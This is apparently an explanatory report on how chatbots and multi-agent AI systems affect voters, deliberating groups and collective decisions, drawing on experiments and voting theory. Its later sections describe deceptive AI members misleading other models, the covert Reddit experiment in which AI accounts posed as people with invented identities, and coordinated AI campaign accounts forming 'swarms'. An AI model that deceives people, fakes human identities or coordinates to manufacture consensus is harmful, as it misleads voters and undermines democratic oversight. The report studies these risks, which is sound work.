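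Researchers have repeatedly asked ordinary chatbots the same political questions to test whether the models favour one side. Kulp (2025) describes the largest such effort, in which an MIT team asked a dozen models 12,000 questions almost daily during the 2024 presidential race and collected more than 16 million answers. The traits that models associated with each candidate shifted during the race, so a measurement from July might not have held in October.

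Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers who studied the 2026 midterms found that chatbots' answers vary by user, though the researchers thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias. Answers can also vary by language. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English.

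These studies measure what models write, but a slanted answer may not change anyone's mind. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024) tested whether talking to a model shifts voters' preferences. In the study, 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. The models were not asked to persuade anyone, yet the Democratic nominee's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. However, the study had no control group, and the models are now several generations old.

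*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025) used a stronger design, randomly assigning Democrats and Republicans to a chatbot with a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant, or a neutral stance. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They could consult the chatbot freely before deciding. People who used a slanted chatbot moved their spending towards its political side, even when that side was the opposite of their own.

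The experiment shows that people do not reliably filter out a chatbot's slant when they use it for help. It can't show how much ordinary chatbots influence people, because the researchers deliberately gave theirs a strong slant. A mild slant would presumably have a smaller effect on each person, but it would reach everyone who used the model.

Chatbots can also slant their answers towards what the user already thinks. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select facts that reinforce a voter's existing leaning, making the voter more confident without teaching them much. Johnson noticed this and called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". An audit that checks whether answers lean liberal or conservative on average could miss this slant, because answers that flatter each side would cancel out.

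### What voters learn

Whether chatbots leave voters better informed depends on what the voters would have used instead. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2026) reports randomised experiments with 2,858 people in Britain, in which some participants researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent. The result held across several issues, models and prompts.

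This is good evidence that asking a chatbot does not generally misinform people. It does not contradict the audits, because a person can learn a lot about immigration policy from a chatbot and still get the wrong deadline for fixing a signature. That error could easily not show up in an average gain in knowledge, and it might matter more on election day.

Knowledge and opinion can also change together. Someone who learns from a chatbot that a tax costs more than they thought may reasonably turn against it. A misleading claim could produce the same shift, so an experiment that measures only opinions can't show whether the chatbot's influence was good or bad.

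### A standard for good influence

*DeliberationBench*, which compared policy discussions with chat about travel, proposed a standard taken from *deliberative polls*. Organisers of these polls recruit a representative group of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, and have them discuss a set of proposals in small groups and question experts. Participants state their opinions before and after, and the change is an estimate of how the public's views would move if people had the time and information to think a question through.

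The researchers then checked whether chatbots moved people in the same direction as deliberation, as a chatbot with a good influence should tend to do. They found that, on average, proposals that gained support in deliberation also gained support after conversations with chatbots.

This standard is appealing because nobody has to decide which policy is right, and because it does not treat every change of opinion as harm, which would count a good teacher as a manipulator. But it measures only the opinions people end up with. A chatbot could use invented statistics to move voters in the same direction as deliberation would, and it would score as well as one that gave them honest reasons.

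The effect of a consistent political slant could also look like learning. If deliberation raised support for eight liberal proposals and lowered it for two conservative ones, a chatbot that favoured liberal policies would match all ten shifts. To distinguish slant from learning, researchers would need proposals on which deliberation moved people against the chatbot's leaning.

The deliberative polls may be a poor guide on some questions. Their results depend on who wrote the briefing material and when, and a chatbot that knows about later events might rightly lead people to different conclusions. The polls also concern policies, so they can't show how an informed public would choose between two candidates for county judge, the sort of race where voters told NPR they rely on chatbots.

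## Language models as members or advisers of a deciding group

Members of deliberative polls, juries and hiring committees learn from each other as well as from experts. Language models can now take part in their discussions by prompting quiet members to speak, drafting a statement for the group to approve, advising the members, or joining the group as members themselves. A model in any of these roles can affect the decision without being told to take a side, as can an ordinary chatbot answering a voter's questions.

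### The hidden-profile task

A group should decide better than one person because its members know different things. Psychologists use a *hidden-profile task* to test whether groups take advantage of this. In this task, the group can identify the right choice only if members share what each alone knows.

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla must hire one of three candidates. The best candidate is the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three can see some of the ratings, and each also has a private sheet that lists more ratings.

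| Exceptional ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only on Ana's sheet | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only on Ben's sheet | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only on Carla's sheet | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Ana sees three exceptional ratings for A and one for each of the others, so she favours A. Ben sees three for B and two for A, and Carla sees three for C and two for A. An immediate vote would produce a three-way tie, but A would win easily if they pooled their sheets. However, Ben and Carla have little reason to mention A's exceptional ratings, because neither supports A.

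Real groups often fail at this task. They spend their time discussing what everyone already knows, and members tend to mention facts that support their own first choice. Some say nothing, and the group may settle on an early favourite before anyone has compared the options.

### Two experiments with different results

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave a hiring task like this to 138 groups of three strangers, who discussed it by text. A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, each member had a facilitator whose messages nobody else could see, and in the rest, one facilitator wrote to the whole group.

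Whenever someone posted a message, GPT-5 scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative the group was neglecting. It sent the highest-scoring type of message only if the score was above 70 out of 100. It had no access to the candidates' ratings and was not told which candidate was best.

Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) unanimously chose the best candidate. With each kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 groups (56.5 percent) did. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. When the researchers combined the two kinds, facilitation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.7, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 5.6.

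The groups succeeded without sharing everything they knew. Between them, members held six private facts about the best candidate. Unaided groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of these facts, groups with private facilitators 1.9, and groups with a shared facilitator 2.3. Only the increase with a shared facilitator was statistically significant.

Both kinds of facilitator had a clearer effect on agreement. Groups with a facilitator sent about 60 percent more messages agreeing on a candidate and were much more likely to vote unanimously. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so a facilitator that helped two correct members win over the third would raise the score without changing the majority's choice.

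Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found no such improvement. They asked 281 groups of five to choose a city for an international sporting event. Each group had no help, a written reminder to share information, a human facilitator recruited from the participant pool, or GPT-4o as facilitator.

With GPT-4o's help, groups mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than unaided groups did. Every member contributed a new fact in 61 percent of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39 percent of unaided groups. But only 23 percent of the GPT-4o groups chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of unaided groups and 30 percent of those with a human facilitator, and these differences could be due to chance.

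The researchers then added up the pros and cons that each group's members had mentioned and worked out which city the group would have chosen on that basis. By that count, 60 percent of the unaided groups and 63 percent of the GPT-4o groups would have chosen correctly. Most groups had therefore heard enough to find the best city, but many chose another one.

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
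|---|---|---|
| Members' first preferences | A different candidate each | The same wrong city |
| How to find the best option | Count the exceptional ratings | Weigh pros and cons |
| Facilitator's timing | When a message seemed useful | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed |
| Arguments for neglected options | Yes | No |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| Bonus for a correct decision | $1.50 each | None |
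| Decision counted as correct | All three members chose it | A majority reported it |

The members' first preferences most likely explain the different results. In the hiring task, one member always started out favouring the right candidate, whereas in the city task everyone first favoured the same wrong city. Facts about that city were also more strongly related to the groups' choices than facts about the best one, which suggests that first impressions affected how members used what they heard.

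The scoring may also have contributed. In 254 of the 281 city groups, all the members reported the same decision, so a facilitator had little room to improve the result by helping members agree.

Córdova and colleagues credit their facilitator's timing and its three kinds of message. In the city task, GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, the chat lasted only ten minutes, and some participants felt rushed. But the experiments differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Running both facilitators on both tasks would be a better test.

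Neither facilitator favoured an outcome. One that did could summarise its preferred candidate's strengths more fully than the others', or argue for alternatives only when the group leaned towards a different candidate. Private messages would make this harder to notice, because members could not compare what each had received.

### A machine that drafts the group's statement

A facilitator leaves the group to word its own conclusion. The *Habermas Machine*, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind tested in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes the conclusion for the group to approve. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a team that includes some of its makers, describe the procedure:

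1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32, that combine these opinions in different ways.
3. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects one or a few drafts to show the group.
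5. The members rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner, and the system uses the criticisms to produce revised drafts in the same way.

In the trial, British participants discussed questions in groups of up to five and endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent preferred the machine's statements, a modest lead over the 50 percent expected if there were no preference.

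The groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the revised statements gave minority views somewhat more weight. Removing parts of the system showed that the predicted rankings and the voting rule contributed most to the high endorsement.

The designers deliberately set aside the quality of the opinions and focused on combining them fairly, so if a group's members shared a false belief, the resulting statement could repeat it and still be highly endorsed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports the scholar Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never treated consensus as the goal of deliberation.

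The system also gives considerable power to whoever controls the drafting. Suppose five residents are discussing a new road. Two want it, two oppose it, and the fifth wants it with a low speed limit. There are three possible statements:

- Build the road.
- Build the road with a low speed limit.
- Do not build the road.

The supporters and the opponents both rank the speed-limit version second, and the fifth resident's second choice is to build the road without the limit. The speed-limit version beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins under a rule that compares drafts in pairs, like the one the Habermas Machine used. If the drafting model never proposes that version, "build the road" beats "do not build the road" by three votes to two, so the choice of drafts determines the result even though the votes are counted correctly.

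Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original system did nothing to make its drafts diverse except prevent exact repeats. Members can use their criticisms to ask for a missing compromise, but they still depend on the drafting model to add it.

The predicted rankings could also distort the outcome. The second model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English, for example, and an operator could deliberately make it misjudge a chosen group. The voting rule is easier to check because it is a fixed procedure for counting rankings that anyone can inspect. The researchers found no link between bias in the statements and changes in participants' beliefs, but nobody in the trial was trying to steer the groups.

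Manipulation would be hardest to detect in very large groups, where no one could read every opinion. One proposal is to divide a thousand residents into a hundred tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the results in stages. Residents could check their own table's statement and see how it was used in the next stage. Another proposal is to show people the model's predictions of their preferences and let them correct any mistakes.

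### Groups that mix people and machines

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had language models take part on the same terms as people. Each group had 24 members, who all looked at the same abstract shape made from tangram puzzle pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random, and each partner described the shape in one sentence. Both then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two descriptions were.

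The table shows how similar the descriptions were in the final round. A score of 1 would mean that everyone's description had the same meaning.

| Machines' share | People | Machines | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

Agreement was slightly higher with a few machines than with none, fell sharply when machines made up a third or half of the group, and rose again at 75 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that a few machines adapted to the people around them, that neither people nor machines yielded at those middle proportions, and that the machines' wording prevailed once they were a large majority.

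The descriptions also differed. The group with three machines settled on comparisons with real things, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 settled on geometric terms such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". By the researchers' measure, all the ideas that lasted in the group with 18 machines had first spread among the machines. People in that group also agreed less with the final description than people in the other group.

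The machines had two advantages over people. Their descriptions were much more alike from the first round, before anyone had interacted, and they changed their wording less from round to round. In another session, where a third of the participants were machines, the researchers told the machines to stick to their own wording. The instruction increased the machines' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions but reduced agreement by about 10 percent.

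However, only one group played at each share in the table. Members of a group influence one another, so one early description that happened to catch on could change a group's result. The apparent fall and rise may partly reflect differences between the five groups. With a smaller model at the same one-third share, agreement was 0.73 instead of 0.53.

The task was also far from politics. Nobody had a reason to care whether the shape was a rabbit or a set of triangles, and people earned more when their descriptions matched their partners'. In the 75 percent group, 18 of each person's 23 possible partners were machines, so copying the machines was the best way to earn money. A voter asked to give up a position on abortion would have much stronger reasons to resist.

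Participants knew that some partners might be machines, unlike people who meet covert accounts in a public forum. They were less willing to adopt a description they thought a machine had written. This reluctance disappeared in groups that were 75 percent machines, but that finding comes from just six people.

### Several AI advisers at once

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people answer an easy visual question after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors on about a third of these trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports 32 percent, and *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports 37 percent.

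Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether machines can pressure people to conform as human groups do. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes two versions of Asch's test with robots, one in which people did not significantly conform and one in which they did. Tsuchiya and Baba say people generally conform to machines more when the right answer is uncertain.

In their own experiment, 348 people in Japan made 50 predictions each on uncertain questions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or would commit another crime. People first answered alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and gave a final answer. Each adviser was right 70 percent of the time, while people working alone were right 64 percent of the time.

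Three advisers helped more than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, people's final accuracy was 73.7 percent with three advisers and 70.6 percent with one. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further, and when the five split three to two, people's accuracy did not significantly improve at all.

Unanimous advisers made people more likely to abandon correct answers. The table shows how often people with three advisers kept a correct first answer when most of the advisers were wrong.

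| Prediction | All three advisers wrong | Two of the three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Wanting a second date | 32% | 65% |

Disagreement from just one adviser made people much more likely to stick with a correct answer. But disagreement also made them less likely to accept good advice. On income, people switched from a wrong answer to the advisers' right one 90 percent of the time when the advisers were unanimous, and 46 percent of the time when they were split. Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the advisers agreed, so some of these differences may come from the questions themselves.

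Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because the advisers were usually right when they all agreed. The weight their agreement deserves depends on how independent they are. Independence is also a condition of the jury theorem, the classic argument for majority voting. These advisers were simple prediction rules that the researchers derived from the same 500 cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Similarly, a voter who consults three chatbots could get the same error three times if all of them rely on the same web page.

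In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied live discussion instead of written advice. Each of 127 British and American participants joined a group chat with three GPT-4o agents and gave their opinion before and after each of four rounds. Some participants faced three agents that always opposed them. Others had two supporters and one opponent. In a third condition, the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

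On factual questions, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and furthest. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the differences were smaller and less consistent. When the supporters changed sides one at a time, people's confidence rose later and kept rising, perhaps because they took the growing agreement as additional evidence.

People with two supporters changed their opinions least, but most of the group agreed with them, so that condition can't show how much a single ally helps against a hostile majority. The measure of opinion change also counted movement away from the agents, and some people did move away. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordination and held their original view more firmly. An operator trying to persuade people with several agents would therefore have to make them seem independent as well as unanimous.

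### One deceptive member among models

Several language models can also discuss a question among themselves and give people only their conclusion. Developers often hope that the models will catch each other's mistakes, but two experiments from 2026 show that one dishonest member can easily prevent this.

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave 120 short stories about characters moving an object from place to place to groups of five copies of the same model (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5). Each copy was given only what one character had seen, but together the five had enough information to work out where the object ended up. They exchanged testimony, discussed it for three rounds and voted.

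When every member was honest, a majority identified the true location in 72.5 percent of runs. When the researchers told one member who had seen the final move to deceive the others, the figure fell to 14.2 percent. Both figures exclude that member's vote. About half of the failures ended in a majority for the false location, and the rest ended with no majority or with the group admitting that it did not know.

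In one story, a turnip moves from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and finally back to the pantry. Hannah and Lucas both see the last move. In the deceptive version, Hannah falsely claims that the turnip later went back into the bottle. Lucas can truthfully report the move to the pantry without contradicting her, because her invented move supposedly happened afterward. A careful person could also be misled. Yan and colleagues used other lies too, such as presenting an old report as recent, but invented moves like Hannah's did the most damage.

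The false account still misled the group when the member who gave it had left. In a further test with GPT-5.5, one member left before the discussion began. A majority found the truth in 93 of 120 stories when that member had given no testimony, and in 37 when it had lied before leaving. The honest members kept repeating and defending the false account among themselves.

When three observers with no evidence of their own joined the discussion, majorities for the false location fell by 90 percent across the whole group. But majorities for the truth also became less common, because the observers mostly made the group less certain. Adding such observers could be useful where a wrong decision is worse than a delay.

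*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared what models wrote in a discussion with the answers they gave in private. For each of six models, ten copies spent 16 rounds discussing a factual question, such as which city the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in. One or three of the copies kept insisting on a false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each of the others the same question in a separate request that the group could not see.

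| Deceptive members | Other members giving the false answer privately at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 44.8% |
| 3 | 60.5% |

When three members were deceptive, the others privately gave the false answer after 51.6 percent of their turns but endorsed it in the discussion only 19.7 percent of the time. Otherwise, they usually avoided the subject or treated the claim as one possibility. Anyone who read only the discussion would have greatly underestimated how many had adopted the false answer.

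The private question asked each model to answer from its knowledge and the discussion, so some models may only have been summarising what the group had said. To test this, Huang and colleagues asked the same models for their own view, and the share giving the false answer at the end fell only from 58.8 to 53.1 percent.

Members that still gave the right answer privately often failed to defend it, rejecting the false claim in only 61.9 percent of their turns. A larger group gave little protection. When one honest model faced one deceptive model, the honest model ended with the false answer 45.6 percent of the time. With nine honest members, the figure was 39.3 percent on the same questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

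How much a model knew did not predict how well it resisted deception either. Two models each answered 85 percent of the questions in one set correctly before the discussion. When the group included three deceptive members, one model abandoned a quarter of its correct answers and the other four fifths.

These percentages cannbe applied to a jury, a committee or an electorate, and Yan and colleagues warn against generalising their results to human groups. Each group consisted of copies of one model, so an argument that worked on one member was likely to work on the others. Jurors differ in experience and temperament, can watch a witness's manner, and may know who has lied before. The models in Huang's experiment saw only the last five rounds when they answered privately, while people remember things from before the discussion and can consult someone outside it.

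Research on people has found a similar gap between public and private answers, so this result might carry over to them more easily. Majorities mainly get people to agree in public while privately keeping their own view, but persistent minorities tend to change private opinions more than public ones. The deceptive models were also a minority and had the same kind of effect, though the cause may not be the same. People often hide a change of mind because they worry about what others will think of them, and nothing in the experiment shows that this explains the gap in the models' answers.

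## Many apparent voices from one source

Voters vary more than the copies of one model in those experiments, but many can still make the same mistake if they get their information from the same source. The jury theorem gives a way to calculate how much this matters.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that votes between two options, one of which is better for everybody. His jury theorem assumes that each voter is more likely than not to recognise the better option, and that everyone votes for the option they think is better. It also assumes that the voters' errors are independent, so one voter being wrong makes the others no more or less likely to be wrong.

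If each of *n* voters is right with probability *p*, and *n* is odd so that there are no ties, the probability that the majority is right is:

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of different sets of *k* voters. The rest of the formula is the probability that the members of one particular set are right and everyone else is wrong.

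If three voters are each independently right 55 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.55³, or about 0.166, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.408. The majority is therefore right about 57 percent of the time. The same calculation gives about 84 percent for 101 voters and more than 99.9 percent for 1,001.

By the same arithmetic, a majority vote makes a misinformed group less accurate than its individual members. If each voter is right only 45 percent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 16 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further. The theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer, and many political disputes are about values or interests.

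### Thirty voters with the same adviser

Suppose that 30 of the 101 voters now copy one adviser, who is right 80 percent of the time. The other 71 still judge for themselves and are right 55 percent of the time. The adviser is better than any of the voters, but the group does slightly worse than before:

- When the adviser is right, the group already has 30 correct votes and needs 21 more from the other 71 voters. It is almost certain to get them.
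- When the adviser is wrong, the group needs 51 correct votes from those 71, which happens about 0.3 percent of the time.
- Overall, the group is right with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.003, or about 80 percent.

The average voter's accuracy has risen from 55 to 62 percent, but the group's accuracy has fallen because 30 people are now wrong at the same time. If each of the 30 had an independent adviser of the same quality, the group would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

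Sharing a source can help a group. An adviser who was right 90 percent of the time would raise the group's accuracy to about 90 percent. But the group would depend almost entirely on that adviser's honesty. If the adviser recommended the worse option every time, the group would choose correctly only 0.3 percent of the time. An adviser who did this with only 10 followers would still reduce the group's accuracy from 84 percent to about 46 percent.

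### A panel of AI advisers

A voter can also put the same question to several chatbots and treat them as a small jury. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often such a panel would appear divided, with at least two advisers on each side, assuming that the advisers are independent and equally accurate.

Adding advisers makes the majority more reliable but also makes disagreement more common. With 20 advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, yet the panel is divided in about 61 percent of cases. A voter who took disagreement as a sign that nobody knows the answer would often ignore a correct majority answer.

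When advisers are less than 80 percent accurate, a large enough panel is divided more often than its majority is right. This first happens with 14 advisers at 70 percent accuracy and with six at 60 percent. As a panel of *K* advisers grows, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly as (2√(p(1 − p)))^K, where *p* is each adviser's accuracy, and the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly as p^K. The two rates are equal when p = 0.8, and above that the chance of a wrong majority shrinks faster.

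A narrow vote deserves less trust than a clear one. If 14 advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right about 94 percent of the time overall, but only about 85 percent of the time when they split eight to six.

Unanimity is harder to interpret when advisers may share a source. When three independent advisers with 70 percent accuracy all agree, they are right about 93 percent of the time. If all three repeat the same web page, they always agree but are still right only 70 percent of the time. Sasahara and colleagues suggest checking whether a panel splits less often than independent advisers would, which can be a sign of shared errors. Easy questions also produce agreement, so the comparison has to allow for difficulty.

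### A sender who wants one option to win

The adviser so far has made honest mistakes. A strategic sender knows which option is better and wants A to win regardless.

In 300 hypothetical elections, A is the better option in 100 and B in the other 200, but voters can't tell which elections are which. Without further information, they always choose B. The sender recommends A in all 100 elections where A is better and in 100 of the 200 where B is better. Voters know the sender follows this rule.

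Voters therefore hear A recommended in 200 elections, and the recommendation is right in exactly 100 of those, so they are indifferent between the options. If ties go to A, it wins 200 of the 300 elections, although it is the better option in only 100. The sender doesn't need the tie rule, because giving one fewer false recommendation would make A slightly more likely than not to be the better option when voters hear it recommended.

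The voters gain nothing from the sender's knowledge, because they choose correctly in 200 of the 300 elections, the same number as if they ignored the recommendations and always chose B. Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion* because the voters update their beliefs correctly, by Bayes' rule, and the sender still benefits.

A sender can do even better with private messages. *Social Media and Democracy* (Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman, 2022) studies a platform that sends each voter a separate message about whether A or B is better. Each voter also has independent information that is right 55 percent of the time. When A is better, the platform tells everyone so. When B is better, it tells each voter the truth with 30 percent probability and otherwise says that A is better.

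A voter who hears "A is better" should believe it, because someone whose own information favoured A is now 64 percent sure of A, and someone whose information favoured B is 54 percent sure of A. So when B is better, about 70 percent of voters choose A, and in a large electorate A almost always wins. A single voter deciding alone would choose B 30 percent of the time, so the majority does worse than one person, which is the reverse of the jury theorem's result.

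The platform can win even when its messages favour B overall. In one scheme, it wrongly recommends B in 47 percent of messages when A is better, and wrongly recommends A in only 43 percent when B is better. The errors in B's favour narrowly fail to change the minds of voters who lean towards A, while the messages for A win over voters who lean towards B. An auditor who only counted false messages would conclude that the platform was helping B.

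However, Gradwohl and colleagues prove that no such scheme can guarantee A's victory if the voters' own information is more than about 71 percent accurate. The model also has only one platform, with no rival to contradict it. But it assumes that voters know who is sending the messages and by what rule, which works in the voters' favor.

### The argument for synthetic consensus

Covert accounts take that knowledge away. Suppose a voter who is undecided between A and B reads five posts by apparent neighbours, all in favour of A, and believes that each neighbour is right 60 percent of the time. If the five judged independently, the voter should now be 88 percent sure of A. If one person wrote all five posts, they count as one opinion, and the voter should be 60 percent sure. If that person would have praised A regardless, the posts are not evidence for A, and the voter should stay at 50 percent.

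Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that language models will make this kind of deception much more effective. Their article appeared in *Science* in January 2026. It describes "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts, and its case for synthetic consensus has four main premises:

1. The accounts can keep persistent identities and remember what they have said.
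2. They can coordinate towards a shared goal while varying their tone and content.
3. They can adapt to people's reactions in real time, with little human supervision.
4. People change their opinions to match what their peers seem to think, more than in response to evidence. This is known as *social proof*.

If all four premises hold, one operator could shift opinion by making a view look popular in many communities at once. Schroeder and colleagues call the resulting harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms, advertisers and moderators behave. The evidence for their premises is uneven. Researchers have measured parts of each premise, mostly in separate experiments, but the complete swarm is still a forecast.

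### Persistent identities: the covert experiment on Reddit

The closest thing to a field test took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted machine-written replies on the forum without telling its users.

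*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes the method. Software selected posts that could be answered without knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each to one of three kinds of reply. Models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment.

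| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Model saw the post and the writer's inferred age, gender, politics and so on | 18% |
| Model saw only the post | 17% |
| Model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary users' replies | 3% |

Personal details made almost no difference, which fits the small gains from personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. They also found that training models on successful conversations did little, and on Reddit the model trained that way came last.

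The comparison with ordinary users is less reliable. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to humans or machines, and ordinary users don't submit the best of 16 drafts. The rates also cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the team left out posts that were later deleted. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments overall, or about 8 percent. That is still well above the rate for ordinary users, although the two counts are not directly comparable.

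Some of the success may have come from lying about who was speaking. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts, after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. In 43 percent of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history. In 65 percent, it appealed to first-hand experience, which no language model has. The experiment can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of these invented identities and experiences.

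The accounts remained active for months and earned more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. According to the researchers, no user suggested that the comments were machine-written. This is good evidence that covert accounts can go undetected in a community of keen debaters. It is weaker evidence that they can maintain persistent identities, because the published method has no step for keeping an account's story consistent across comments.

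The experiment also did not test synthetic consensus. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts rarely appeared in the same discussion. They also argued against whatever the poster believed and did not promote a common cause.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on April 26. Reddit banned the accounts. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university also said the results would not be published. The persuasion rates therefore come from a short summary that the team wrote while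 the experiment was still running.

### Coordination and adaptation

The evidence on coordination comes from simulation. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network of 50 accounts, all run by language models. Ten were campaign accounts instructed to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election. Half of the 40 leaned towards the campaign's message and half against it.

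The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the campaign accounts knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew which other accounts were on their side. In the third, they also met in a private channel after every five rounds of posting to review how their posts had done and propose tactics. A separate agent then turned the proposals into a ranked list.

Just knowing who their teammates were made the accounts coordinate almost as closely as holding strategy meetings did. They followed and praised each other more, shared the same posts, and spread the hashtag sooner. An operator might therefore need to give the accounts little more than a list of their teammates. But the ordinary users were also models, so their use of the hashtag is no evidence of how people would respond.

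The accounts' messages also became more alike as coordination increased. This counts against part of the second premise, that a swarm can coordinate while sounding varied. Similar wording is one sign investigators use to spot coordinated accounts. An operator could instruct the accounts to write differently, but Orlando and colleagues did not test whether the accounts would still coordinate as well.

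The same simulation provides some evidence of adaptation, because the accounts in the third arrangement changed tactics in response to feedback. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a scoring model on real changes of opinion, which is further evidence that models can learn from people's reactions. However, that model learned from tens of thousands of completed conversations, each with a measured result.

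Schroeder and colleagues predict something much faster, with swarms running millions of small tests on live audiences and spreading the winning messages at once. Limited audiences would make this difficult, because an operator needs about 15,000 readers per version to reliably tell a message that works on 11 percent of readers from one that works on 10 percent. Likes and replies are easy to count, but a popular post is not necessarily persuasive.

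### Social proof

Laboratory experiments support the fourth premise. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, for example, unanimous advisers led people to abandon correct answers. People also tend to overcount voices that share a source. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated related signals as independent, an error that synthetic consensus exploits.

Other findings suggest limits. In Lee and Lee's study, some people who debated three AI agents suspected the agents were coordinating and held their own view more firmly. In the shape-naming experiment by Chen and colleagues, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought a machine had written it, but more willing if it resembled their own or the group's typical wording. A covert account that passes as human and copies the group's wording would avoid that reluctance and benefit from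 the resemblance.

All of these people knew that they were in an experiment and had to pay attention. On social media, people scroll past most of what they see and also hear from friends and family. No one yet knows how many fake neighbours it takes to change a real voter's mind, or whether any number would be enough.

### Comments sent to public bodies

A dozen officials are easier to reach than an electorate. Many agencies must invite public comments before they make a rule, and a large number of separate letters can look like as many independent opinions.

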